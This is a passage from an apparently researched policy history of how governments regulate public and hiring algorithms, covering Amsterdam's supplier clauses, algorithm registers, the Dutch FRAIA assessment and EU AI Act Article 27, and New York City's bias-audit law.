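Buyers have attached at least five versions of the clauses to tenders on TenderNed, the Dutch government's website for public tenders, which is the clearest evidence that anyone uses these texts. Amsterdam's draft appears once as a supplement to its own purchasing terms and once as a supplement to the national ones, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*. A general edition for municipalities, *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*, repeats the city's articles almost word for word. A version marked final, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025), dates from July 2025, so buyers were still using the texts after the EU clauses came out.

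The city of Den Bosch (Gemeente 's-Hertogenbosch) issued its own edition of *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2022), under the same title as the general one. In it, the city forbids anyone to copy the document for third parties without its written permission, which is odd because the model clauses were written for sharing.

Clauses attached to a tender are much better evidence than a download or an endorsement, because companies that want the work have to read them and account for them in their price. The tender doesn't show whether the winning supplier negotiated the clauses away, whether a city ever carried out an audit, or whether any resident received an explanation.

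U4SSC, a United Nations smart-city programme, also spread Amsterdam's ideas. Its *Redefining smart city platforms* lists six minimum requirements for suppliers of algorithmic systems, including procedural and technical transparency. The technical transparency requirement is stricter than Amsterdam's because the buyer gets the source code to explain the model to residents, with no mention of an audit. Such a requirement is easier to include in a list of recommendations, like this one, than in a contract that a vendor has to sign.

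American lawyers have also taken an interest in the EU clauses. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* shows which articles correspond in the two 2025 versions. American cities, however, already had a domestic source of vendor documents.

### San José and the GovAI Coalition

San José's documents spread from the city to its peers. In November 2023 about 50 public agencies joined in the GovAI Coalition, which San José started so that governments could share documents for buying and using AI. In March 2024 the coalition released its first templates: an AI policy for an agency's own staff, a FactSheet on which a vendor describes its system, and a vendor agreement that supplies contract terms. The coalition had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025 and moved to a nonprofit in 2026.

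San José drew on the federal NIST framework for its approach to risk. The framework recommends that organisations have policies for the risks of third-party software and data, but leaves them to work out how. San José turned this general advice into documents, including a vendor form, that a purchasing officer can attach to an email, and other agencies could adopt them without studying the framework. Amsterdam did much the same with the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, one of the sources for its clauses.

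A shared form can help small buyers get answers from large vendors. A vendor can ignore a questionnaire from a single town, however good it is. If hundreds of agencies send the same one, the vendor can answer it once and reuse the answers, and it could lose many sales by refusing. This only works if agencies send the form, and the membership figure doesn't measure how many do.

Joining is the least demanding step. An agency might join and only read the documents, adopt the policy for its staff, or make the FactSheet a condition of sale. The total of 850 counts all of these agencies. A better figure would come from comparing members' published policies with the template, as Memon and colleagues did with school guidance and the TeachAI toolkit, and then searching members' tenders for the FactSheet. The policy comparison would probably give the higher number, because an agency can adopt a policy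 by itself but needs a vendor's cooperation to get a completed FactSheet.

A vendor fills out a FactSheet about its own product, so the form is a self-assessment unless the agency tests the answers. It is binding only if the contract makes it so, for example by attaching the completed form and treating a false answer as a breach. Amsterdam's clauses provide both safeguards by letting the city audit the supplier and set a deadline for repairs.

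The five questions therefore have firmer answers in Amsterdam's contract than in San José's form. Amsterdam's supplier must comply once it signs, use of the system triggers the duties, the city can check compliance, and failure to comply leads to default. Agencies using the coalition's documents each decide all of this themselves, including whether a vendor that leaves the form blank can still win the contract.

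If agencies published completed FactSheets online, outsiders could count them to see how often vendors cooperate, and could compare what one vendor told different buyers. Amsterdam's clauses provide for something similar. The supplier must, on request, fill in an entry for whichever algorithm register the city chooses, and the city may publish the information.

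## Public algorithm registers from Amsterdam and Helsinki to national inventories

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened a public algorithm register, probably the first in the world. An algorithm register is a website where a government lists the automated systems it uses and describes each one under the same headings. The idea spread quickly, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works on AI policy, had counted 69 active registers, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). Some later registers credit the two cities. Few of the registers tell residents how to challenge a decision.

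### What the first entries contained

The cities worked with Saidot, a Finnish start-up whose software ran both sites. Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020), in *Public AI Registers*, their joint white paper, suggested these contents for any government that wanted to start its own:

| Section | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Overview | The system's goal, the people it affects and how it works, in plain language |
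| Accountability | The responsible department, a contact person and the suppliers |
| Datasets | The data used for training and in operation, and where they came from |
| Data processing | The type of model and how the team measures its performance |
| Non-discrimination | What would count as unfair bias, and how the team tests for it |
| Human oversight | How people can intervene, and what training they need |
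| Risks | Known risks, measures against them and any formal assessments |
| Explainability | The reasons for individual outcomes, if the system is highly automated and has significant effects |

City staff wrote the entries with their suppliers, and no outside body had to check them. Departments took part voluntarily, as Meeri Haataja, Saidot's chief executive, explained in The Batch's *Transparency for smart cities*. The white paper mentions more than thirty AI projects in the two cities, but in 2021 the registers held only eight entries. Helsinki had five, mostly chatbots that answered questions on topics such as parking or pregnancy. Amsterdam had three, including a program that estimates how likely somebody is to be illegally renting out a home to tourists.

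An Amsterdam homeowner could learn from that entry that the program existed, what data it used, whether an official looked at the results and whom to contact. The entry described only the system, so it wouldn't reveal a personal score. The white paper also had no section on how to object to a decision, although it listed contesting decisions as one purpose of transparency.

Haataja and colleagues described the register they had built as a foundation and not a solution in itself, and warned that trade secrets might require new supplier contracts. Amsterdam's contract clauses partly addressed this problem by requiring suppliers to help fill in a register entry.

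### Registers that credit the two cities, and registers that don't

The closest copy of the Amsterdam and Helsinki model came from Eurocities, a network of more than 200 large European cities. Seven of its members wrote a common schema (a fixed list of fields) "based on the example set by Amsterdam and Helsinki", according to Eurocities' *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The slides in Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) show that the schema goes beyond the white paper, with fields for the alternatives a city considered and for its objection procedure. The schema marks some fields as required, but no city has to use it.

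The Dutch government opened a national register on 21 December 2022. In a letter to parliament that day, the state secretary for digitalisation wrote that the field list drew on the national audit office's framework, several impact assessment methods and existing registers, including Amsterdam's (Ministerie van BZK, *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister*, 2022). The Dutch and Eurocities field lists may have started as one document, since the Eurocities template is version 0.3.1 and the Dutch register recognises entries in a version 0.3.1 of its own standard. Amsterdam merged its register into the national one in January 2025, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026).

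The Dutch guide *Inventarisatie algoritmes 2023* (2023), which the software supplier Centric prepared in consultation with the interior ministry (BZK), has 34 fields, including one for the objection procedure. BZK's later standard, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), dropped this field. Organisations can still explain how to object in the field on the pros and cons of using an algorithm. Its instructions give the example of a car that scans parked vehicles and mention that drivers can always object to a fine. Peljto and colleagues note that the Eurocities schema requires a description of the training data, while the Dutch standard has a single free-text field for all data.

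Scotland's register has no schema of its own and is linked to the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers by the software platform they share.

The United Kingdom and the United States seem not to have copied the cities' registers. The British government issued its *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021) a year after the cities' launch, with a first tier of basic fields such as the tool's name and purpose. The law firm Burges Salmon connects the standard with Britain's own work on bias in algorithmic decisions, and no known source credits Amsterdam or Helsinki. The American requirement for federal agencies to keep inventories dates from December 2020, less than three months after the cities' launch, which left little time for copying.

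| | Evidence of borrowing from the two cities | Who must publish | Field for objections or appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocities schema | Official statement | Nobody | Yes |
| Dutch national register | Official statement | Nobody by law, as of late 2024 | In 2023, but not in the 2024 standard |
| UK standard | None found | Central government departments, since 2024 | Yes |
| US federal inventory | None found | Federal agencies | Yes, but agencies often leave it blank |

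The two national schemes with no documented influence from Amsterdam impose a stronger duty to publish than the Dutch one does. According to Ministerie van BZK (2023), the Dutch parliament asked for a mandatory register, and ministries agreed to list at least their high-risk algorithms by 2025. According to the 2024 standard, however, there was still no law requiring registration. On 5 June 2026 the register had 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69 of these descriptions. Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda hadn't joined.

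### What 8,368 records have in common

Das and Guha made the broadest comparison so far. They collected 8,368 records from national registers and two international collections, which together cover 72 countries. Some systems appear twice. They left out registers run by a single city, including the original ones in Amsterdam and Helsinki. Because governments name their fields differently, they matched them to 23 common ones. For instance, "human review required" and "human involved in the final decision" both count as human involvement.

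Das and Guha then measured how alike each pair of registers was with Jaccard similarity, the number of fields both registers have divided by the number that at least one has. For example, if registers with 10 and 13 fields share 8, they have 15 different fields in all and a similarity of 8/15, or 0.53. The average across 120 pairs was also 0.53, and scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. Chile and Colombia were the most alike, which fits with neighbours copying each other, but the next most similar pair was Mexico and a European collection.

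Das and Guha found no significant convergence among registers adopted around the same time, which should be more alike if governments copied whatever was current. Registers adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for the rest. When Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the adoption dates at random, a gap that large appeared in about 18% of the shuffles (p = 0.184).

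I wouldn't read much into that null result. It rests on only sixteen registers, and 82 of the 120 pairs fall into the "close in time" group, which leaves little contrast to detect. Das and Guha don't treat similar schemas as proof of borrowing, and dissimilar schemas don't rule it out, since a government can borrow the idea of a register and write its own fields. The Dutch letter to parliament is better evidence than any similarity score.

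The list of shared fields is more informative. Every register in the comparison gives the system's name and the responsible organisation, and nearly all give the type of technology, a description and the system's status. After that the numbers collapse:

- **Appeals:** one register, the American one.
- **Risks:** two, the Dutch and the American.
- **Legal basis:** two, the French and the Dutch.
- **External evaluation:** two, the French and the American.

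These counts may be slightly low. The British template, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021), also has fields for appeals and risks, so the British data in the comparison probably came from a shorter version of each record. Even so, most governments that opened a register left out the parts that would help someone dispute a decision.

Calling a list of AI systems a register guarantees little about what it contains. Amsterdam, Argentina and Singapore all publish such lists, but Argentina's has only five of the 23 fields in the comparison, and Singapore's is a catalogue of technologies on offer, with almost half of its records from one university.

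### Why a long form can be half empty

The American inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but on average agencies complete only 54.9% of them. Argentina completes all five of its fields, and Singapore all eight. Das and Guha separate two causes of missing information, forms that lack a field and officials who leave a field blank, and counting fields detects only the first.

Completion rates alone understate how much the American records contain, though. At 54.9% of 21 fields, a typical American record has eleven or twelve filled in, more than Singapore's eight. The problem is which fields are blank, and Das and Guha single out the appeal process as one with a low completion rate.

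A central office can easily add a field to a form, but each agency then has to find the answer. Sometimes there isn't one, because nobody tested the system for bias or arranged a way to appeal. About 45% of the American records describe systems still in development, which may not have an appeal process yet. Wray (2023), in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, reported more ordinary obstacles in the cities, such as staff time, unclear definitions and suppliers' confidentiality. Leaving a field blank usually has no consequence, although the Dutch website shows "field not filled in" for some important fields, which is slightly embarrassing for the organisation.

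Centric's guide, for example, contains ready-made descriptions of the company's software so that municipalities can register it easily. One product checks people's reports of a change of address and flags, among other things, those who move often and homes that seem overcrowded. The field for its risks is blank. For another product, which helps officials decide on welfare applications, Centric says the risks are not worth mentioning, partly because officials can overrule the system. A municipality that pastes in these descriptions will have a fairly full entry, written by the company that sells the software. The national register now offers suppliers' descriptions as templates in its web form, according to Algorithm Register's *Release notes*.

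### Ethics theater, or a useful chore?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers within a month of their launch as a way to make AI an ordinary public service. He argued that officials would behave better simply because somebody might be watching, and that the cities could easily add more systems later. In the best-known criticism of the registers, *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that he took a handful of voluntary entries far too seriously.

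Cath and Jansen mainly objected to what the registers left out. The registers had nothing on policing or welfare, although a Dutch court had recently ruled against the government's welfare fraud detection system, and a scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud had brought down the government. Amsterdam's entry on parking control didn't cover the commercial vehicles that scan the same streets, and its crowd-monitoring entry didn't cover the police's facial recognition trials in the same places. The city later dropped the crowd-monitoring entry from its homepage without a clear explanation. Cath and Jansen called the result "ethics theater", by analogy with security checks that make travellers feel safer without protecting them. They also objected that cities register a system only after deciding to use it, so the process skips the question of whether they should use AI at all.

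They were a little harsh in calling the entries uncontentious, since a program that picks out suspected illegal landlords is an enforcement tool. But they also predicted that the most sensitive systems would be left out, and the law has since largely proved them right on policing. The Dutch letter allows exceptions for criminal investigation, defence and intelligence, and the EU AI Act puts high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public section of its database. The prediction holds less clearly for welfare, since Centric prepared descriptions of two welfare products for municipalities to register.

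Defenders of registers now claim less for them than Floridi did. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, told Digital Government that registration is only a starting point and that the real work is the discussion about safeguards. The best evidence for this view is a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues summarise. Dutch watchdogs and oversight bodies told Nieuwenhuizen that the published entries were of limited use, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. But filling in the form, which Nieuwenhuizen called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks.

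Writing a register entry makes the writer think about an algorithm's risks, but if a town copies its supplier's paragraph about them, nobody in the town has to do that thinking.

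## The Dutch human rights assessment and Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The Dutch government's standard questionnaire for assessing how algorithms affect fundamental rights is the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch). Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. Few entries in the government's algorithm register include such an assessment. Article 27 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a similar assessment from many organisations that use high-risk AI, although that duty now starts only in December 2027. Article 27 clearly influenced the second version of FRAIA, but the evidence that FRAIA influenced Article 27 is weak.

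### Four parts and seven steps

The English edition, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2022), has four parts. Part 1 covers why the organisation wants an algorithm, including its objective, its legal basis and the public values it might harm. Part 2 covers the data and the algorithm itself. Part 3 covers how officials will use the output. Part 4 covers fundamental rights such as privacy, equal treatment and the right to contest a decision. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the tool has no scoring system.

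A group works through the questions together. The project leader, a legal adviser and an expert in the policy area work on all four parts, and others, such as the data scientist, join where they are useful. A citizen panel and an interest group are listed only as optional participants in Part 1. People affected by the algorithm may therefore help define its purpose, but they have no role in deciding whether the harm to their rights is acceptable.

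Part 4 takes the team through seven steps for each right:

1. Identify the right that the algorithm affects.
2. Check whether a specific law, such as data protection law, already governs the matter.
3. Rate the interference as red (serious), yellow or green.
4. State the objectives.
5. Ask whether the algorithm is likely to achieve them.
6. Ask whether a less harmful method would do.
7. Decide whether the objectives are weighty enough to justify the remaining harm.

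The colour sets the standard of proof for the later steps. The closer the interference comes to the core of a right, the stronger the team's evidence has to be. In its guidance, the ministry concedes that no choice of colour is objectively right and asks the team to explain its choice.

The guidance gives an invented example of an algorithm that predicts social security fraud. The algorithm would check people of certain national origins more often, so the team rates the discrimination red. Fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, and the algorithm passes the tests of suitability and necessity, but it fails the last step because the stigma outweighs the benefits. Its effect on the right to a legal remedy is rated green and passes.

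### A parking scan car

van den Berg and van Berkel (2025), in *Algoritmes in actie*, a casebook from the Utrecht group behind the tool, discuss cars that several municipalities use to find unpaid parking. A 360-degree camera records number plates, and software checks each plate against payments and permits. If the driver has a right to park, the system deletes the data. If not, an official reviews the case and may issue a fine.

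In Part 1 the team would name the problem (drivers who don't pay) and the values on each side. The car is supposed to be fairer than an inspector because every parked vehicle is equally likely to be checked. But the camera also films whatever else is in the street, so the municipality has to decide whether anyone may use those images for another purpose, such as spotting banned gatherings.

Part 2 covers how accurate the algorithm is and how the team knows. A woman in the east of the country kept receiving fines from a city she had never visited, because the cars misread a dented plate on somebody else's vehicle as hers. Part 3 covers what role people play in the decision and whether there are enough qualified staff to correct the system. Officials were supposed to review each case but evidently missed this error more than once.

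One municipality completed the assessment for its scan car. For privacy, it carried out a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires before risky uses of personal data, and it cannot link a scanned plate to a person. Equality is harder to protect because the car cannot recognise the parking card that drivers with a disability display behind the windscreen, so they regularly get fines they don't owe. Municipalities tried a digital card linked to a number plate, but the holder has to register it again in every other municipality. A disabled child with several carers needs a new link each time the car changes.

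The casebook assigns no colours, but a team would struggle to defend green for a system that repeatedly fines disabled people by mistake. Step 6 would then matter most, because a less harmful method is available. An inspector could look at the windscreen before anyone sends a fine. This would lose some of the efficiency that the municipality bought the car for, and step 7 requires the team to state whether that efficiency justifies the harm.

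### Fifteen pilots

In 2023 the interior ministry paid Utrecht University and the government's pool of technology specialists to guide public bodies through the tool. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis et al., 2024) covers fifteen pilots at fourteen organisations, including seven municipalities, the tax authority, the military police and one foundation. The ministry had planned to work only with municipalities, but too few applied.

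The standard format was five hours, usually spread over three days, plus a short intake and evaluation. Groups ranged from three to twenty people, and the report recommends four to eight. At that size, the sessions take 20 to 40 hours of staff time, excluding preparation. Five hours was ample for many cases but too short for others, especially where the team still had choices to make. Part 4, which covers rights, got only the last hour.

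Participants liked the process, and according to the report, those who were sceptical at first were always pleasantly surprised. One organisation said the sessions had "brought things to light" that it needed to act on. In some pilots the algorithm affected no fundamental right but raised ethical objections serious enough for the team to take the case back to the people responsible. The report doesn't say how many systems changed as a result. The university normally had no access to the completed forms, and almost every organisation brought an algorithm that was already built or in use, when changes are most expensive. The pilots are therefore good evidence that the tool prompts useful discussion, but poor evidence that it makes systems safer. The participants were also volunteers, as Straatman and colleagues acknowledge.

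They recommended a quick scan to show which algorithms need the full process, an independent moderator, and a shared pool of trainers for small organisations. They also wanted to combine the tool with the data protection assessment and align it with the AI Act. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article by facilitators of the pilots, also calls for an informal community of users.

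Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) later checked whether 570 answers in ten completed assessments addressed their questions. Four assessments were thorough, but the other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Six privacy assessments from the same organisations were all reasonable to excellent, perhaps because the law has required such assessments for years. The ministry had invited dozens of organisations to take part and only five sent documents, so the typical human rights assessment may well be worse than these ten.

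Blijden and colleagues also found that teams often filled in the form poorly after a good discussion. That is encouraging for the team, but it doesn't help an auditor, a court or a resident who has only the form.

### How Article 27 took shape

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal did not require deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. They would only have had to use information from the provider, which builds the system, in any data protection assessment they already had to carry out. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not add a fundamental rights assessment to its December 2022 position. The European Parliament added one in June 2023, and negotiations with the Council then cut it down.

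| | Parliament's version, 2023 | Final Article 27, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers covered | All users of the listed high-risk systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, with the same exception |
| Affected people | Involve their representatives and allow six weeks for replies, with an exemption for small firms | No duty; the preamble says deployers "could" involve them |
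| Harm that the deployer can't mitigate | Do not use the system, and inform the authority | No provision |
| Publication | A summary, from public authorities and the largest platforms | A summary in an EU database, from public authorities |

The final text requires the deployer to describe six things: the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It must complete the assessment before first use and update it when something relevant changes. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submits the completed official questionnaire.

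Article 27 does not require the deployer to weigh the harm against the benefit. An agency with the fraud algorithm from the Dutch example could describe the stigma accurately, list its complaint procedure, notify the authority and switch the system on. Other laws might still stop it, since discrimination is illegal regardless of any assessment. Under the Dutch assessment, the team would have had to answer "no" on its own form to the question of whether the benefit justified the harm.

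The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, must write the questionnaire and was still developing it in February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, requires the office to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". Deployers may now refer to their data protection assessment, or copy in parts of it, where it overlaps with the fundamental rights assessment.

The same amendments delayed Article 27, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, the ones Article 27 covers, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

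Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard came out only in October 2026. But those standards mostly concern providers. A city can write down whom its welfare software affects without one, though it does need the provider's instructions and an authority to notify.

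### Which way the influence ran

The Dutch tool could have influenced Article 27, since it came out two years before Parliament's text and both cover the context of use, the people affected, human oversight and complaints. But neither the article nor its preamble credits the tool, and there is no known official statement of a link or matching passage. *FRAIA*, a 2024 slide presentation by Muis, who co-wrote the tool, quotes the new legal duty and lists four other European countries that use the tool (Norway, Finland, Austria and Italy). It doesn't suggest that the duty came from Utrecht, though a co-author would have had good reason to mention it.

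Both texts may also have a common source. The EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines recommended a fundamental rights impact assessment before development, and the Dutch tool cites those guidelines. Data protection law had established the general format a year earlier. Article 27 also omits the most distinctive part of the Dutch tool, which is weighing the seriousness of a rights infringement against its purpose. The only evidence that the Dutch tool influenced Article 27 is therefore their similarity, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

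The Act's influence on Dutch assessments is documented. In November 2022, IenW's *AI Impact Assessment* (2022), a separate questionnaire from the Dutch infrastructure ministry, already used red stars to mark the questions that the proposed Act would make compulsory for high-risk AI. The Utrecht tool followed in February 2026. In *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) state that they aligned its second version with Article 27, and they mark the matching questions with an icon. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) presents the tool as a practical way for public bodies to meet the Article 27 duty.

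The revised assessment kept elements that Article 27 lacks. Teams still weigh rights against the algorithm's purposes. In a new closing part, they recommend whether to use the algorithm and list action points and remaining risks. They can submit this to the responsible official or politician, who also has to decide whether to accept those risks. The assessment still covers algorithms outside the Act, such as simple rules with direct legal consequences for people. It can therefore be used for the scan car, which probably isn't high-risk under the Act because parking fines aren't on its list of sensitive uses.

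| Question | The Dutch tool | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody by law, though the cabinet has said that new high-risk government algorithms need a human rights assessment of some kind | The deployers in the table above |
| Trigger | The organisation's choice, preferably early in a project | First use of a high-risk system, from December 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody outside; the second version sends the advice to a responsible official | The authority receives the results but doesn't have to approve them |
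| What is published | Nothing automatically; organisations can add the results to the algorithm register | A summary, from public authorities only |
| What happens on failure | Nothing | National penalties; the 2024 text leaves Article 27 off the list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million |

Article 27 has stronger rules on who must comply and on notification, while the Dutch tool has harder questions. A Dutch municipality that uses the tool's second version for a high-risk system gets the benefits of both. Article 27 doesn't require municipalities to use the Dutch tool, and once the AI Office's questionnaire is ready, a busy municipality may prefer that shorter official form.

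### Participation and paperwork

Civil society groups wanted much more than the final article requires. In November 2021 more than a hundred organisations called for deployers to be required to carry out and publish these assessments. They argue that affected people should take part because officials don't know what they have overlooked. The scan car case supports this argument, since a disabled driver could have told the team about the windscreen card in the first meeting. The evaluation by Blijden and colleagues also supports it. They concluded that organisations too often answer from their own point of view and leave out the views of the groups they might harm.

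Because publication is not required, outsiders have to request the assessments. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, filed freedom-of-information requests with ten municipalities for their impact assessments and bias analyses. Dutch members of parliament have also pressed for publication, and the cabinet answered that organisations "can" put the results in the register.

One reasonable argument against publishing everything is that the Dutch tool is meant to get officials talking frankly about a project's faults, and they may say less if journalists can read the minutes. Blijden and colleagues got their ten assessments only by promising not to name the organisations. Publishing a summary of the remaining risks and the reasons for accepting them would avoid most of this problem. The Act will require public authorities to publish something close to this, but not banks or insurers.

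Governments and firms complain mainly about the workload. Staff shortages kept several Dutch organisations out of the pilots, and outside developers said they would have to bill their clients for the extra hours. The vast majority of participating organisations thought it redundant to do both the human rights assessment and the data protection one, because the questions often overlap. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time.

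The complaint about overlap is partly fair, and letting deployers reuse answers is a sensible fix. But deployers may treat the data protection assessment as sufficient. That assessment mainly covers personal data, and the scan car's worst fault, fining the wrong people, had little to do with privacy and could happen even if a municipality deleted every number plate on time.

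## New York City's hiring audits and Colorado's AI Act

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor measure what their hiring software has already done, whereas Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to predict how a system might harm people. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Legislators in other states began copying both laws before anyone could know whether they worked. Few New York employers have published an audit, and Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any company had to comply.

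### What a New York audit measures

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

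The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. The ratio is the group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage, divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives an example in which a résumé-screening tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The impact ratio for women is 47.0 ÷ 48.0, or 0.98.

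In the same example, the tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%), a ratio of 0.79. That is just under 0.8, the American rule of thumb for possible discrimination, which pymetrics used as its fairness threshold in Singapore's framework. Selecting one more of those women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because one selection can change a small group's ratio this much, the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading numbers, but it also leaves many audits without a ratio for Native American applicants.

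For tools that score applicants without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the department's example, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median on a tool that rates "culture fit", which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The department confirms in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

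The median may also have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, a tool could score equal shares of men and women above the median and still fill the interview list with men.

### How the rules narrowed the law

Local Law 144 applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, a phrase the council didn't define. The department defined it after two drafts and two public hearings. Under the final rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit, while another employer using the same software may need one.

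Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, noted that employers could apparently use a tool without an audit whenever its role fell outside those three situations. The final rule did widen the scope on one point, as the department dropped a requirement that the software's makers had refined it with particular testing methods (Mondaq, *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*).

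The department's rules also weakened candidates' right to avoid the software. The statute requires a notice that lets candidates request another selection process, but under the rules employers don't have to provide that process. A general notice on the careers page is enough, even if the employer posted it months before the vacancy opened.

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, cites an earlier study of the public comments, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool. In *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* (2021), Freedberg, Ray and Paretti of the law firm Littler had warned that the law would make a broad range of hiring software "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. So the law lost much of its reach between the statute and the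 city's own rules, without any other government copying it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

On paper, Local Law 144 does better on the five questions than most of the templates in this history. It requires private employers to get an outside audit of their hiring software every year and publish the results, and it imposes fines for violations. But each employer decides whether its software is covered.

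*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers then checked their findings. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

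The researchers could not say that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no public audit might not use such software, might use it in a way that falls outside the rule, or might be hiding an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are required to. Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check for missed documents. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and because the students never submitted applications, they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

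An employer with a bad result also has a good reason not to publish it. The city's fines total at most $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence in one. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. Employers are probably publishing the good results and withholding the others, although *Null Compliance* can't prove it.

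Gerchick and colleagues gathered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 reports. More than half (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is below 0.8. The rules allow "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers may also rely on pooled data from other companies that use the same tool, so a reader often can't tell whether an audit describes the company that posted it.

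Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and auditors are not allowed to guess. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants gave no sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be almost 1.3. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

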